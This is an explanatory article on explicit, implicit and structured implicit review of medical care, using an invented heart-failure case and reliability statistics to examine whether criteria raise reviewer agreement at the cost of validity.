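# Explicit criteria in quality review: do reviewers agree more because less is measured?

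## What are explicit, implicit and structured implicit review?

Quality review in medicine means looking back at the care a patient received and judging how good it was. Hospitals use it to learn from deaths and complications, insurers and governments use it to compare providers, and researchers use it to find out whether a policy change has made care better or worse. Reviewers usually work from the patient's medical record, or chart, which contains staff notes, test results and prescriptions. In explicit review, also called criterion-based review, the reviewer scores the case against a list of criteria written in advance. In implicit review, also called holistic review, an expert reads the record and gives an overall judgment by their own standards. Structured implicit review lies between the two, because the expert still judges the care but does so by answering set questions and filling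 in rating scales about phases or aspects of the case.

Reviewers who work from explicit criteria usually agree with one another more. Since the 1960s, critics have suspected that this is because these reviewers measure less. People who grade AI systems now face a similar choice between scoring an output against a written list of criteria (a rubric) and asking for an overall verdict.

### One patient, three reviews

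An invented case shows how the methods differ. A 78-year-old woman comes into hospital with heart failure, meaning that her heart pumps too weakly for her body's needs. Her ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, is 30%. At that level, guidelines recommend an ACE inhibitor or one of two related types of drug. But her kidneys work poorly, and they nearly failed when she took an ACE inhibitor the year before. Her doctor considers this, withholds all three types, prescribes other treatment and arranges blood tests. Suppose that this is the right decision.

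An explicit reviewer searches a patient's chart to answer questions on a form, such as "ejection fraction 40% or below: ACE inhibitor or related drug prescribed?" This extraction of specified facts is called chart abstraction, and it does not require a doctor. Brook, McGlynn and Cleary (1996), in *Quality of Health Care*, describe a nurse or medical-record technician who compares what clinicians did with what they should have done and reports the proportion of criteria met. Most of the work goes into writing the criteria. Donabedian (1981), in *Advantages and Limitations of Explicit Criteria*, says this takes time and a great deal of professional knowledge, but that trained nonprofessionals can then prepare the abstracts under supervision. He quotes Lembcke, who developed such a method in the 1950s and compared it to a cookbook that anyone who can read can follow, but left the final interpretation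 to physicians.

How the woman's care is judged depends on how the criterion treats exceptions. It fails under a criterion that allows none, but criteria in use are often more forgiving. For example, *CMS135 v14.0.000 eCQM Flow* (2025), the 2026 specification of a US measure for this treatment, leaves out patients whose records document a medical or personal reason for not prescribing the drug. In its worked example of 50 patients, 5 meet an exclusion, 15 have a documented reason and 20 received the drug, so the score is 20 out of 30, or 67%. If nobody had written down those 15 reasons, identical prescribing would have scored 20 out of 45, or 44%. A case with no recorded reason counts as a failure, labelled "not prescribed, reason not given" in the wording that the vendor MDinteractive reproduces from an earlier version. So the woman either drops out of the count or counts against her doctor,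 depending on whether the doctor wrote the reason down. The calculation gives no credit for a correct decision to withhold the drug, and it doesn't test whether a documented reason was sound.

In an implicit review, an experienced cardiologist reads the same chart without a form. Brook, McGlynn and Cleary list three questions that the reviewer may answer: whether the process of care was adequate, whether better care could have improved the outcome, and whether, given both, the overall quality was acceptable. The cardiologist sees the kidney results, finds last year's episode in the old notes and probably approves the care, even if the treating doctor never stated the reason for it. A second cardiologist may think a low dose with close monitoring was worth trying, and rate the care lower. Neither has misapplied a rule, because the review gave them none. Donabedian says such reviews depend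 entirely on the reviewer's judgment and integrity unless the reviewer gives detailed reasons.

Implicit review is also expensive, with what Donabedian calls a "voracious appetite for professional time". He also cites a warning from Morehead, who spent her career on the method, that even eminent physicians may do it badly. Its advantage is that an expert can review any case in the field, whereas nobody can write specific criteria for every illness and combination of illnesses. The Institute of Medicine's *Methods of Quality Assessment and Assurance* (1990) raises the same difficulty about the evidence behind the criteria, which may exist for some patients but not for every mix of risk factors and coexisting conditions. Evidence may be missing, for example, for patients who have both heart failure and failing kidneys.

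*Outpatient Care* (Broder, Oken and colleagues, 2002) defines structured implicit review as review that specifies the key aspects of care and the sources of data but leaves the judgment of quality to the individual reviewer. Much of the early work came from the US research organisation RAND. Rubin, Kahn and colleagues (1990), in *Guidelines for Structured Implicit Review of the Quality of Hospital Care*, wrote a form for physicians to use across medical and surgical conditions, with guidelines that also served as training material. Pearson, Chang and colleagues (1997), in *An Implicit Review Method for Measuring the Quality of In-hospital Nursing Care*, drew up 19 questions for reviewing the nursing care of heart-failure patients. The questions cover assessment, then the identification and management of problems, and end with a rating of overall quality.

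Dharmar, Marcin and colleagues (2007), in *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*, adapted the RAND forms for children in emergency departments. Two specialists in paediatric emergency medicine rated four aspects of each case (gathering information, reaching a diagnosis, initial treatment, and plans for discharge and follow-up) and then the overall quality of care. They used a seven-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", and each chart took about 15 minutes. The form specified what to rate but left the standard to the doctors' judgement, since they received no explicit instructions on how to score the individual items.

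One version of structured implicit review, from English hospitals, also asks reviewers to write down their reasons. In *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review*, Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2013) had 40 physicians comment on admission, initial management, later management and care overall, and score each from 1 to 6. A 1 meant that care fell short of current best practice in at least one significant area, with actual or potential harm to the patient, and a 6 meant excellent care that met best practice. The physicians had a full day of training and a set of national guidelines, but they used their own judgment. One of them, scoring a heart-failure case at 1, complained of a "pitiful dose" of furosemide, a drug that clears excess fluid. That dose would have met a criterion that required only that the patient receive such a drug.

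For the woman in the invented case, a reviewer using this form might score initial management 5 or 6 and write that the doctor was right to withhold the ACE inhibitor. If the chart gave no reason for withholding it, the reviewer could criticise the record-keeping and still approve the decision. The approach is in regular use. Structured judgement review is the recommended method for national mortality reviews in the UK, according to *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*.

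### Process, reliability and validity

The reviewers in the invented case were all judging the process of care, meaning what clinicians did for the patient, not its outcome, meaning how the patient fared. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *Measuring healthcare quality* (2019) gives aspirin on arrival after a heart attack as an example of a process indicator and death within 30 days as an example of an outcome indicator. Brook, McGlynn and Cleary observe that if a hospital gave its heart-attack patients no treatment at all, most of them would still survive. A process review would find poor care in every case, while a review of outcomes would show a much smaller difference from good care. They cite a study in which care was rated adequate for 2% of patients using explicit process criteria and for 63% using implicit judgment of outcomes. That gap is hard to interpret for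 the present question because the two methods differed both in whether they were explicit or implicit and in whether they judged process or outcome.

The Institute of Medicine defines reliability as the degree to which measures of quality agree when they are repeated over time, applied by different people or applied in different settings. Chart-review studies mostly report inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different reviewers score the same cases, relative to the differences between the cases. Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Two technicians working from the bare criterion would both record "not prescribed" for the woman with heart failure and fail her care, so they would agree perfectly and both be wrong. Low reliability is also a problem. If two cardiologists give opposite verdicts on one decision, at least one of them is mistaken,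 and a hospital that hears from only one cannot tell whether that one is right.

There is no perfect measure of quality to check other measures against, so researchers assess validity indirectly. One way is to examine content validity, which is how well the criteria cover what good care consists of. A heart-failure list that includes the drug but omits kidney function has less content validity. Practical constraints often shape the list. *Quality of care assessment in geriatric evaluation and management units* drew its indicators from information already in charts, so that trained staff could complete the tool across Québec at reasonable cost, and acknowledged the limits of this choice.

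Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same thing correlate. Dharmar and colleagues asked each reviewer how likely they would be to want the treating physician for their own child, and compared the answers with the other reviewer's total scores. The correlations were 0.47 and 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. When the team averaged the two reviewers on both measures, the correlation rose to 0.95, but the same two people had supplied both averages, so the figure partly reflects each reviewer's consistency across the two measures. Even a high correlation between independent reviewers may not show that their scores reflect the care given if both read the same incomplete chart.

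Review scores have predictive validity if they predict patients' outcomes. In a US study of 11,250 hospital patients described by Brook, McGlynn and Cleary, the quarter of hospitals with the lowest explicit process scores had about 5 or 6 more deaths per 100 admissions than the top quarter, after adjustment for how ill the patients were on arrival. Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety*, found only limited correlation between hospital outcomes and either explicit or implicit scores. They compared 20 hospitals, against 297 in the US study, and used publicly available hospital-level figures that they considered too insensitive. The weak correlation may therefore be due more to the outcome data than to the reviews.

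The remaining approach is to compare the review with direct observation of the care. Researchers can watch or record a consultation, or send a standardized patient, a trained actor who visits the clinician and reports what the clinician did. Brook, McGlynn and Cleary give the example of a woman newly diagnosed with breast cancer. She may not remember whether the doctor discussed the options for surgery, and the doctor may not have noted it, but an audiotape would have recorded the conversation. Observation can show whether the chart is accurate and complete, but somebody still has to judge whether what the clinician did was wise.

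### Percentage agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It flatters reviewers when nearly every case passes. Suppose that two reviewers each read the same 100 charts, each pass 90 of them, and agree on 90. They both pass 85 charts and both fail 5, and each fails 5 that the other passes. If they had handed out their passes at random, they would still have both passed 81% of the charts (0.9 × 0.9) and both failed 1% (0.1 × 0.1), which makes 82% agreement by chance. Kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

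kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each reviewer had passed only half the charts, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

The effect appears in real data from the emergency-department charts. Dharmar and colleagues report that the two specialists agreed in 85.4% of cases on whether the gathering of information was acceptable. One found it acceptable in 91.6% of cases and the other in 84.8%, so chance alone would have produced about 79% agreement, and kappa works out at roughly 0.31. On the full seven-point scale, the correlation between their rankings of the patients was only 0.24.

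For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from the reviewers. If differences between cases contribute a variance of 1 and the reviewers' inconsistency also contributes 1, the ICC is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If the same reviewers are equally consistent on a ward where care hardly varies, so that differences between cases contribute only 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. An ICC therefore depends on the cases reviewed as well as on the review method.

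The ICC also depends on which form is used and whether reviewers' scores are averaged. Some forms ignore a consistent difference in leniency, so a generous and a severe reviewer who rank patients alike can still have a high ICC, while other forms count that difference as error. In the emergency-department study, the ICC for the total score was 0.65 for the mean of the two reviewers but 0.48 for a single reviewer, so a published ICC is hard to interpret without knowing how many reviewers contributed to each score.

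None of these statistics reflects what the reviewers were agreeing about. Two technicians who check whether a chart contains a kidney test, or a prescription for an ACE inhibitor, only have to agree on what was recorded. Two cardiologists who decide whether it was right to withhold the drug have more room to differ, because they are judging whether care was good. In a comparison summarised in *Health Care Quality*, nurses and physicians reviewing one set of charts reached fair to moderate agreement on whether a complication had occurred, but poor agreement on the quality of care. This difference is the basis of Donabedian's main worry about explicit criteria, that they may gain reliability at the expense of validity. If the technicians reach a kappa of 0.9 and the cardiologists 0.4, the technicians have agreed more consistently about what the charts contain, but their agreement doesn't settle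 whether it was right to withhold the drug.

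## Why might explicit criteria raise agreement and lower validity?

Donabedian's worry about explicit criteria goes back to a dispute in the 1950s and 1960s. Some researchers wanted reviewers to follow written rules, and others thought that no set of rules could replace an expert.

### The dispute over written criteria

Lembcke published his method of medical audit in 1956, using operations on the female pelvic organs as his example. He wanted hospitals, doctors and outside auditors to be able to use the method and understand it in the same way, and Donabedian says he meant it to deserve the name "scientific". He also had reason to distrust opinions already in the chart. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian 2005, first published 1966) describes one hospital where the pathologist reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65% of tissue samples. Lembcke put the true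 figure at 5 to 8%. Even a good expert who trusted those reports would have judged the care on false evidence.

Fitzpatrick, Riedel and Payne, a group in Michigan, came to a similar view in 1962 while trying to decide which patients had stayed in hospital too long or not long enough. They thought that reviewers who weighed all the facts of one case at a time became subjective and lenient, because they came to see every case as unique. Comparing patients with statistical averages was no better, because it treated them as interchangeable. Their solution was to keep reviewing individual cases but apply the same general criteria to each.

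Morehead and her colleagues rejected written criteria in a 1964 study of the hospital care that Teamsters union members and their families received in New York. They told their reviewers to ask whether they would have treated this patient in this way. They argued that written criteria force care into "a rigid framework" that may not suit the patient, because people's bodies react to illness in endlessly different ways. A reviewer therefore needs as much flexibility in judging a case as a competent physician needs in treating one. The invented patient with heart failure and failing kidneys is the kind of exception they had in mind.

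Lembcke partly addressed this by using the record of the best hospitals to set an acceptable rate of compliance, rather than expecting every case to meet his criteria. This left room for situations the criteria did not cover. But the allowance applies to a hospital's total, not to any one patient. If the best hospitals comply in 90% of cases, another hospital can also reach 90% even if all of its departures from the criteria are mistakes. Donabedian suspected that some departures were hard to defend even at the best hospitals.

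In the reviews by Morehead's group, two reviewers read each record independently, justified their conclusions in writing and then discussed their differences. They sorted care into two classes, agreeing in 78% of cases at first and in 92% after re-examining their disagreements. Donabedian thought this comparable to the agreement that another researcher, Rosenfeld, had achieved with much more detailed standards. He also pointed out in 1966 that nobody had yet directly compared the reliability of detailed and loose methods. It was therefore only an assumption then that explicit criteria made reviewers agree more, and he raised the possibility that, if they did, they would also reduce validity.

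By 1981 Donabedian was calling this the most important criticism of explicit criteria. He thought designers who wanted a specific and reasonably complete list would be tempted to narrow their definition of quality to fit. They would keep the technical core and be most likely to drop the "softer" parts, such as how the doctor dealt with the patient as a person. The length of the list was also a problem, because a short list sets a low standard and a long one tempts doctors to order tests the patient doesn't need. He also distinguished errors in using a method, such as an implicit reviewer's carelessness or indulgence, from errors in the criteria themselves. Every reviewer who correctly applies a wrong criterion repeats the same mistake.

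Donabedian sided with Morehead, but he saw several advantages in explicit criteria. People who work in an organisation need to know the standards by which others will judge them, and to trust that reviewers apply those standards consistently. Anyone can inspect and challenge a written criterion, and patients as well as doctors can help to write it. He had already noted the lower cost. He also thought explicit criteria could find the grosser failures of technical care, which he considered all too common, and so could at least screen cases for closer review.

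### Three premises and how to refute them

The criticism combines three claims, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. Reviewers agree more about things that staff record or count than about things that call for judgment.
2. People who design explicit criteria keep the items on which reviewers agree.
3. The items they leave out carry clinical judgment, and the remaining items do not stand in for it.

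If the claim about recordable items is right, the same reviewers scoring the same charts should agree more on those items than on the other kind. *Intra- and inter-rater reliability of an electronic health record audit* reports a comparison close to this from a chiropractic teaching clinic, where three auditors scored 20 objective and 41 subjective items. The overall kappa was 0.59 for the objective items and 0.44 for the subjective ones. That supports the claim, though the size of the gap depended on who was auditing. For one pair the kappas were 0.72 and 0.46, but for another they were 0.50 and 0.47.

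Rosenfeld found that almost half of the differences between his reviewers arose because the standards were ambiguous or did not cover the situation. In another quarter, one reviewer had missed something in the record. Fewer than a quarter involved different opinions about how to manage the patient. In about half of the initial disagreements between Morehead's reviewers, they agreed on the most serious aspect of the care, but one of them later accepted that he had overlooked other aspects. They failed to resolve disagreements in only 8% of admissions, and just over half of those were honest differences of clinical opinion. If these findings are typical, much of the disagreement in expert review is error, and designers could reduce it with better instructions or a second reading while keeping the questions that call for judgment.

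The evidence that designers select items by agreement is weaker, at least in medicine. A related practice is well known in psychology. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, an article on how researchers build questionnaires, criticizes them for often choosing items by reliability statistics and reporting little evidence of validity. These statistics mostly measure internal consistency, meaning how strongly a questionnaire's items correlate with each other, rather than agreement between reviewers. But the temptation is similar, because a designer can calculate either kind of reliability from the scores alone, whereas validity requires an outside measure of what is being assessed.

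In medical review, much of what to measure seems to be decided before anyone calculates a kappa. Donabedian noted in 1966 that some researchers picked diagnoses for which the chart was likely to contain evidence besides the doctor's own notes, which partly explained why so many studies were about surgery. Most studies also paid little attention to prevention, rehabilitation or the relationship between patient and doctor. He presumed this was because the profession had better standards for technical care. A review designed this way leaves out questions about judgment from the start, so none have to be dropped later for low agreement.

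Designers also drop items for reasons unrelated to disagreement between reviewers. Peterson and Barsamian removed a requirement to test the husband's semen before an infertility operation because they found no case in which doctors had done it. In Clute's Canadian study of general practice, items such as measuring blood pressure failed to separate good doctors from bad because all the doctors did them well. Refuting the claim about selection would require designers' working records showing that they chose items for their clinical importance and kept the ones that reviewers found difficult.

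One objection to the claim that the missing items require judgment is that a list can measure skills that do not appear on it. McAuliffe (1979) argued in *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* that this is possible if the different elements of good care tend to go together. If doctors who order the right tests also take careful histories, a reviewer who checks only the tests will learn something about the histories too. McAuliffe cited several studies that had found such correlations. The correlation between any two items was usually modest, but the items on a long list could together predict a missing item quite well. He added that regulators mostly want to know whether care met a minimum standard, so the highest levels of skill may not matter much to them.

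He did not claim to have settled the matter, and said nobody knew how well this indirect measurement worked in practice. To refute the claim about lost judgment, researchers would have to show that the explicit items predict how well doctors handle cases where the usual rule is wrong. Showing that the items predict one another would not be enough, since doctors could be thorough about routine care and still be poor at recognising exceptions.

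### What reliability does to validity

Even if all three claims are true, explicit review might still give the more valid score. McAuliffe describes a valid measure as pure (it excludes irrelevant influences), complete (it covers every relevant aspect) and representative (it gives each aspect its proper weight). An explicit list that omits judgment is incomplete, but an implicit score may contain many random reviewer errors, which are irrelevant influences. It is possible to calculate how much each fault reduces validity and compare the two.

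Think of the score that a case would get if an endless number of reviewers used the same method and someone averaged their results. Each reviewer's own slips and moods would cancel out, so this average is the error-free score. It is not necessarily the right score, because it keeps any fault that is built into the method. The validity of a single reviewer's score then depends on two things:

correlation of score with quality = (correlation of error-free score with quality) × √reliability

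This is a version of what *A standard for test reliability in group research* (Ellis, 2012) calls the attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Random errors unrelated to quality spread the scores out without changing how much they rise or fall with quality. A correlation divides the shared movement of two quantities by the spread of each, so a wider spread makes it smaller. Since reliability is the share of score variance that isn't random error, and spread is the square root of variance, the correlation is multiplied by the square root of the reliability.

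One head-to-head comparison of the two methods found reliabilities of 0.88 for explicit and 0.52 for implicit review. Suppose that the error-free explicit score has a correlation of only 0.5 with quality, because the list omits so much, and that the error-free implicit score has a correlation of 0.9. These last two figures are invented, since nobody has a perfect measure of quality with which to find the real ones. The results are:

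explicit: 0.5 × √0.88 ≈ 0.47

implicit: 0.9 × √0.52 ≈ 0.65

So implicit review is more valid here, although its reviewers agree much less. Morehead and Donabedian feared this situation, but it arises only when the explicit criteria leave out a lot of content. If the error-free explicit score had a correlation with quality of more than about 0.69, explicit review would be more valid, even with implicit review still at 0.9. More generally, with these reliabilities, explicit review is more valid whenever its error-free correlation is at least 77% of the implicit one. A critic therefore has to show that the criteria omit enough to outweigh the errors of individual experts.

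The formula also limits how valid each method can be. Because no correlation is higher than 1, validity can't exceed the square root of reliability, as *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* also notes. For a single implicit reviewer with a reliability of 0.52, the limit is 0.72, even if experts are right on average about every case. For explicit review, it is 0.94. High reliability makes high validity possible but doesn't guarantee it, as in the case of the two technicians who both gave the woman's care a failing rating.

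In practice, researchers have to compare review scores with something that is itself unreliable, such as a second expert's opinion or a patient's outcome, which lowers the correlation further. If the comparison measure had a reliability of 0.5 and its only error were random, the figures of 0.47 and 0.65 would fall to about 0.33 and 0.46. McAuliffe thought that poor comparison measures might explain the weak correlations in some studies that tried to validate reviews of care against patients' outcomes.

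### Averaging several reviewers

A hospital that likes expert judgment but dislikes its low reliability can ask more than one expert and average their scores. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Ellis also sets out, predicts the reliability of the average of k reviewers from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For two implicit reviewers this is 2 × 0.52 ÷ (1 + 0.52), or about 0.68. The correlation with quality becomes 0.9 × √0.68, or about 0.74. Adding reviewers raises the correlation much less for explicit review, because explicit review already has little random error.

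| Reviewers averaged | Implicit: reliability | Implicit: correlation with quality | Explicit: reliability | Explicit: correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

It takes seven implicit reviewers to match the reliability of one explicit reviewer, which few hospitals could afford for routine work. On these assumptions, though, hospitals don't need to match it. One expert judging without the list already assesses quality better than any number of reviewers using it, because averaging their scores can't recover what the list leaves out.

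The calculation assumes that the additional reviewers are as good as the original one and judge the same thing. Ellis gives the example of parents rating their own child's aggressiveness, where a researcher can't find more raters of the same kind. Specialists in a rare disease might pose a similar problem. Morehead warns that even eminent physicians can be poor reviewers, which suggests that a second opinion isn't always as good as the first.

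It also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so that when one scores a case too high, the next is no more likely to do so. Some biases do not violate this assumption. One of Rosenfeld's reviewers was consistently more generous than the other, yet both would have ranked the hospitals in the same order. The assumption fails when reviewers share a bias that favours some cases over others, and their shared error then looks like agreement about quality. They may all be impressed by well-written notes, for example, or all have trained at hospitals with the same local habits.

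Suppose that implicit scores have a total variance of 1, of which real differences in quality account for 0.36, a bias shared by all reviewers and unrelated to quality accounts for 0.16, and each reviewer's own errors account for 0.48. Reviewers share the quality and bias components, so the reliability estimated from their agreement would be 0.52. If that agreement came only from real quality, each score's correlation with quality would be √0.52, or 0.72. Because some of it comes from the shared bias, the correlation is actually √0.36, or 0.60. For the average of two reviewers' scores, the same assumption gives a correlation of 0.83, but the true one is 0.69. The average score of an infinite panel would be perfectly reliable, but its correlation with quality would still be only 0.83.

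Explicit criteria can also create a shared bias, as the bare ACE-inhibitor criterion did for the two technicians. But an outsider can find the fault by reading the criteria, whereas a bias in experts' minds may be hard to detect.

Discussion between reviewers also breaks the assumption of independence. When Morehead's reviewers went from 78% to 92% agreement after discussion, they may have corrected each other's oversights, and their account of the disagreements suggests they often did. But Donabedian noted doubts about this kind of reconciliation, since one person's view may prevail for reasons other than its merits. Two scores that reviewers settle through discussion are no longer separate opinions, so the Spearman–Brown formula shouldn't be applied to their agreement.

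### Dropping the items on which reviewers disagree

When reviewers disagree about an item, a designer can rewrite it, train the reviewers better or drop it. Dropping it is the easiest choice, and sometimes the right one. Suppose that quality of care has two equally important parts: carrying out the standard steps and judging when to depart from them. Suppose also that each part has a variance of 1 across cases and, for now, that the two parts are unrelated.

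Suppose a form's score is the sum of two items, each with a true variance of 1. The first asks about the standard steps and has a reviewer error variance of 0.1, so its reliability is 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91. The second has an error variance of 1, so its reliability is 0.5. This second item might be another, vaguer question about the standard steps, such as "was the work-up thorough?", which adds error but no new information. Or it might ask whether the doctor was right to depart from the usual treatment.

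| What the unreliable item asks about | Reliability of the form with it | Reliability without it | Correlation with quality with it | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard steps again | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| The doctor's judgment | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Reviewers disagree equally about the vague question and the question about judgment, and dropping either one makes the form more reliable. But dropping the vague question makes the form slightly more valid, while dropping the question about judgment makes it much less valid. A designer who looked only at agreement would drop both, and could not tell from the agreement figures that dropping the question about judgment was a mistake.

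McAuliffe objects that the two parts of quality are related, which changes the result. If doctors who carry out the standard steps well also tend to have good judgment, the reliable item gives information about both. In this example, once the correlation between the two parts rises above 0.65, the form becomes more valid without the question about judgment, even though that question measures something real. With a correlation of 0.8, dropping the question raises the form's correlation with quality from 0.88 to 0.90. Morehead and McAuliffe therefore disagree partly about how strongly good routine care and good judgment are correlated, which researchers could measure.

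Even with a high correlation, the form would rank most cases better but still give a failing score to the doctor who was right to withhold the ACE inhibitor. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the review. A health ministry comparing hundreds of hospitals may accept some such errors if they are about equally common at each one, but a doctor who faces a penalty over one patient has good reason to want someone to look at the decision itself.

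In 1966 Donabedian proposed an experiment on the trade-off in which reviewers would assess the same records several times, using increasingly structured criteria. Their agreement at each stage would show how much structure it takes to gain reliability. To find out whether validity falls as the criteria become more structured, researchers would also need a measure of the care that is independent of these reviewers and criteria.

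## How much more do reviewers agree when the criteria are explicit?

In a 2010 study, Hutchinson and colleagues carried out part of Donabedian's experiment in nine English hospitals. They had 38 reviewers score the same case notes by both methods, so different patients or different reviewers can't explain a difference in agreement. On average, the reviewers agreed more when they used explicit criteria, but the size of the gap varied widely between groups of reviewers.

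### The same reviewers using both methods

The patients had come into hospital with a flare-up of heart failure or of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The number of sets of notes is 684 in the full report and 692 in a journal article on the same study. Sixteen of the reviewers were doctors in specialist training. The rest were specialist nurses, a few other clinically trained staff, and audit staff with no clinical training. After a day of joint training, each reviewer assessed up to 50 sets of notes per condition from their own hospital.

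Each reviewer began with a structured implicit review, which the report calls holistic. They rated three phases of care from 1 to 6 and overall care from 1 to 10, and wrote comments. They then checked the same notes against a list of criteria (37 for COPD, 33 for heart failure), and the explicit score was the percentage met. The implicit review came first so that a low explicit score wouldn't influence the reviewer's judgment.

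The criteria came mainly from national guidelines. The researchers dropped those that reviewers probably couldn't check from the notes, then asked specialists which of the rest were essential. So they chose criteria partly based on what staff record, but there is no sign that they chose them based on how well reviewers agreed.

For doctors, the pooled ICC was 0.52 with implicit review and 0.88 with explicit review. For nurses and other clinical staff it was 0.46 and 0.74, and for audit staff 0.47 and 0.61. The results for the separate groups are much less tidy:

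| Reviewers | Condition | Implicit ICC (sets of notes) | Explicit ICC (sets of notes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three doctors | Heart failure | 0.67 (49) | 0.65 (46) |
| Two doctors | COPD | 0.33 (48) | 0.65 (50) |
| Two doctors | Heart failure | −0.03 (18) | 0.96 (14) |
| Two non-specialist doctors | Heart failure | −0.44 (12) | 0.64 (12) |
| Two nurses or other clinical staff | Heart failure | 0.74 (21) | 0.69 (21) |
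| Two nurses or other clinical staff | COPD | 0.37 (49) | 0.70 (48) |
| Two nurses or other clinical staff | COPD | 0.27 (26) | 0.86 (25) |
| Two nurses or other clinical staff | Heart failure | 0.22 (48) | 0.27 (50) |
| Two audit staff | COPD | 0.47 (48) | 0.33 (29) |

Reviewers in five of these nine groups agreed clearly more when they used explicit criteria. In the other four, the two methods were close or implicit review did better. (A tenth group, another pair of audit staff, has a figure only for explicit review, 0.69.) Many of the ICCs have wide margins of error. The −0.44, for example, comes from 12 sets of notes, and the true value could be slightly above zero.

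The doctors' average of 0.88 for explicit review is high largely because of one pair, who reached 0.96 on 14 sets of notes. The other three groups of doctors reached only 0.64 or 0.65. When the researchers pooled the groups, they used the common method of giving more weight to ICCs with less statistical uncertainty, and an ICC close to 1 has a narrow margin of error even when it comes from few cases. If every set of notes counts equally, the doctors' average falls to 0.68 for explicit review and 0.34 for implicit review, so the gap stays about the same. For nurses and other clinical staff, the averages become 0.58 and 0.36.

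The earlier comparison of the two methods' validity used the doctors' pooled figures, 0.88 and 0.52. Using 0.68 and 0.34 instead makes little difference. Explicit review would then be more valid if its error-free score correlated with quality at least 70% as strongly as implicit review's error-free score did, instead of 77%.

The pair with the explicit ICC of 0.96 had an implicit ICC of −0.03. They agreed almost perfectly on how many criteria each patient's care had met, but not at all on which patients had received better care. Critics of explicit criteria worry about this pattern, although with 18 sets of notes the true implicit ICC could be as high as 0.43.

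The researchers treated the implicit and explicit scores differently, which affects how fair the comparison is. Before calculating the implicit ICCs, they converted each reviewer's ratings to ranks, so that the 50 ratings of someone who had reviewed 50 patients became positions from 1 to 50. This removed differences in leniency. They did not convert the explicit scores, so any consistent difference between reviewers could still lower the measured agreement for explicit review. The real gap in agreement may therefore be larger than the difference between the ICCs, at least for a hospital that wants to use the scores themselves and not just the order of patients.

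The other two features favoured explicit review. Reviewers already knew the notes when they started on the criteria, which may have helped them find the relevant entries. The explicit score also combines the answers to more than 30 questions, so a reviewer's mistakes partly cancel out, whereas the implicit ICC is based on a single overall rating. Some of explicit review's advantage may therefore come from asking many questions rather than from setting the standards in advance.

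### Reviewers from different professions

Hutchinson and colleagues describe agreement between people from different professions as "poor to non-existent" when they gave implicit ratings of the same notes. That description fits the ratings of separate phases of care better than the overall ratings. For overall care, the ICC was 0.43 between doctors and nurses or other clinical staff, and 0.24 between doctors and audit staff. For initial management, which includes the first choice of treatment, the ICCs were 0.25 and 0.03.

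Doctors agreed with one another more about initial management than about any other phase, with a pooled ICC of 0.70. Pairs of audit staff reached only 0.10. The written comments suggest that this is because audit staff mostly didn't judge the care explicitly, although they filled in the same form as the doctors. In the COPD reviews, 84% of doctors' comments on initial management contained an explicit judgment of the care or something more sophisticated, compared with 52% for nurses and other clinical staff and 13% for audit staff, who often just listed what the notes contained.

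The doctors' 0.70 is also evidence against the idea that reviewers agree poorly whenever a question calls for judgment. It is slightly higher than the agreement in three of the four groups of doctors using explicit criteria. But it has the same weakness as the 0.88, because results for separate groups ranged from −0.31 to 0.81 and the pooling favours the high ones.

The explicit ICCs all come from pairs within the same profession. They show how consistently two auditors apply the criteria, but not whether an auditor and a doctor would give the same patient the same score, which a hospital would need to know before replacing doctors with cheaper reviewers. The average explicit scores were close, at 79% for doctors and 75% for audit staff, but two groups can have similar averages and still disagree widely about individual patients.

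### Did the two methods give similar results?

The study has the same difficulty when it compares the methods themselves. Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that explicit and implicit review gave similar results in the hands of doctors and of audit staff. They converted the overall rating out of 10 to a percentage and subtracted the percentage of criteria met. The average differences were small, and not statistically significant for these two groups:

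| Reviewers | Average explicit score | Average implicit score | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 78.7 | 76.8 | −1.9 | 0.406 |
| Nurses and other clinical staff | 77.5 | 71.2 | −6.3 | 0.005 |
| Audit staff | 75.4 | 78.5 | +3.1 | 0.223 |
| All staff | 77.6 | 75.0 | −2.6 | 0.057 |

If three patients score 60, 75 and 90 by explicit review and 90, 75 and 60 by implicit review, both averages are 75 and the average difference is zero, but the two methods rank the patients' care in opposite order. A rating of 8 out of 10 also isn't clearly equivalent to meeting 80% of a list of criteria. Harder criteria would lower the explicit average without changing the care or the order of the patients.

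A non-significant p-value doesn't show agreement either. It means the data are compatible with no average difference, and noisy scores or a small sample make such a result more likely. The report treats a 3.1-point difference among audit staff as a reasonable level of agreement, but treats a smaller difference of 2.6 points among all staff as no overall agreement. The larger difference has the higher p-value because it comes from 219 pairs of scores and 8 reviewers, while the smaller one comes from 1,109 pairs and 38 reviewers. The doctors' confidence interval is more informative. It runs from −6.7 to +2.9 points, which makes a large difference in their averages unlikely.

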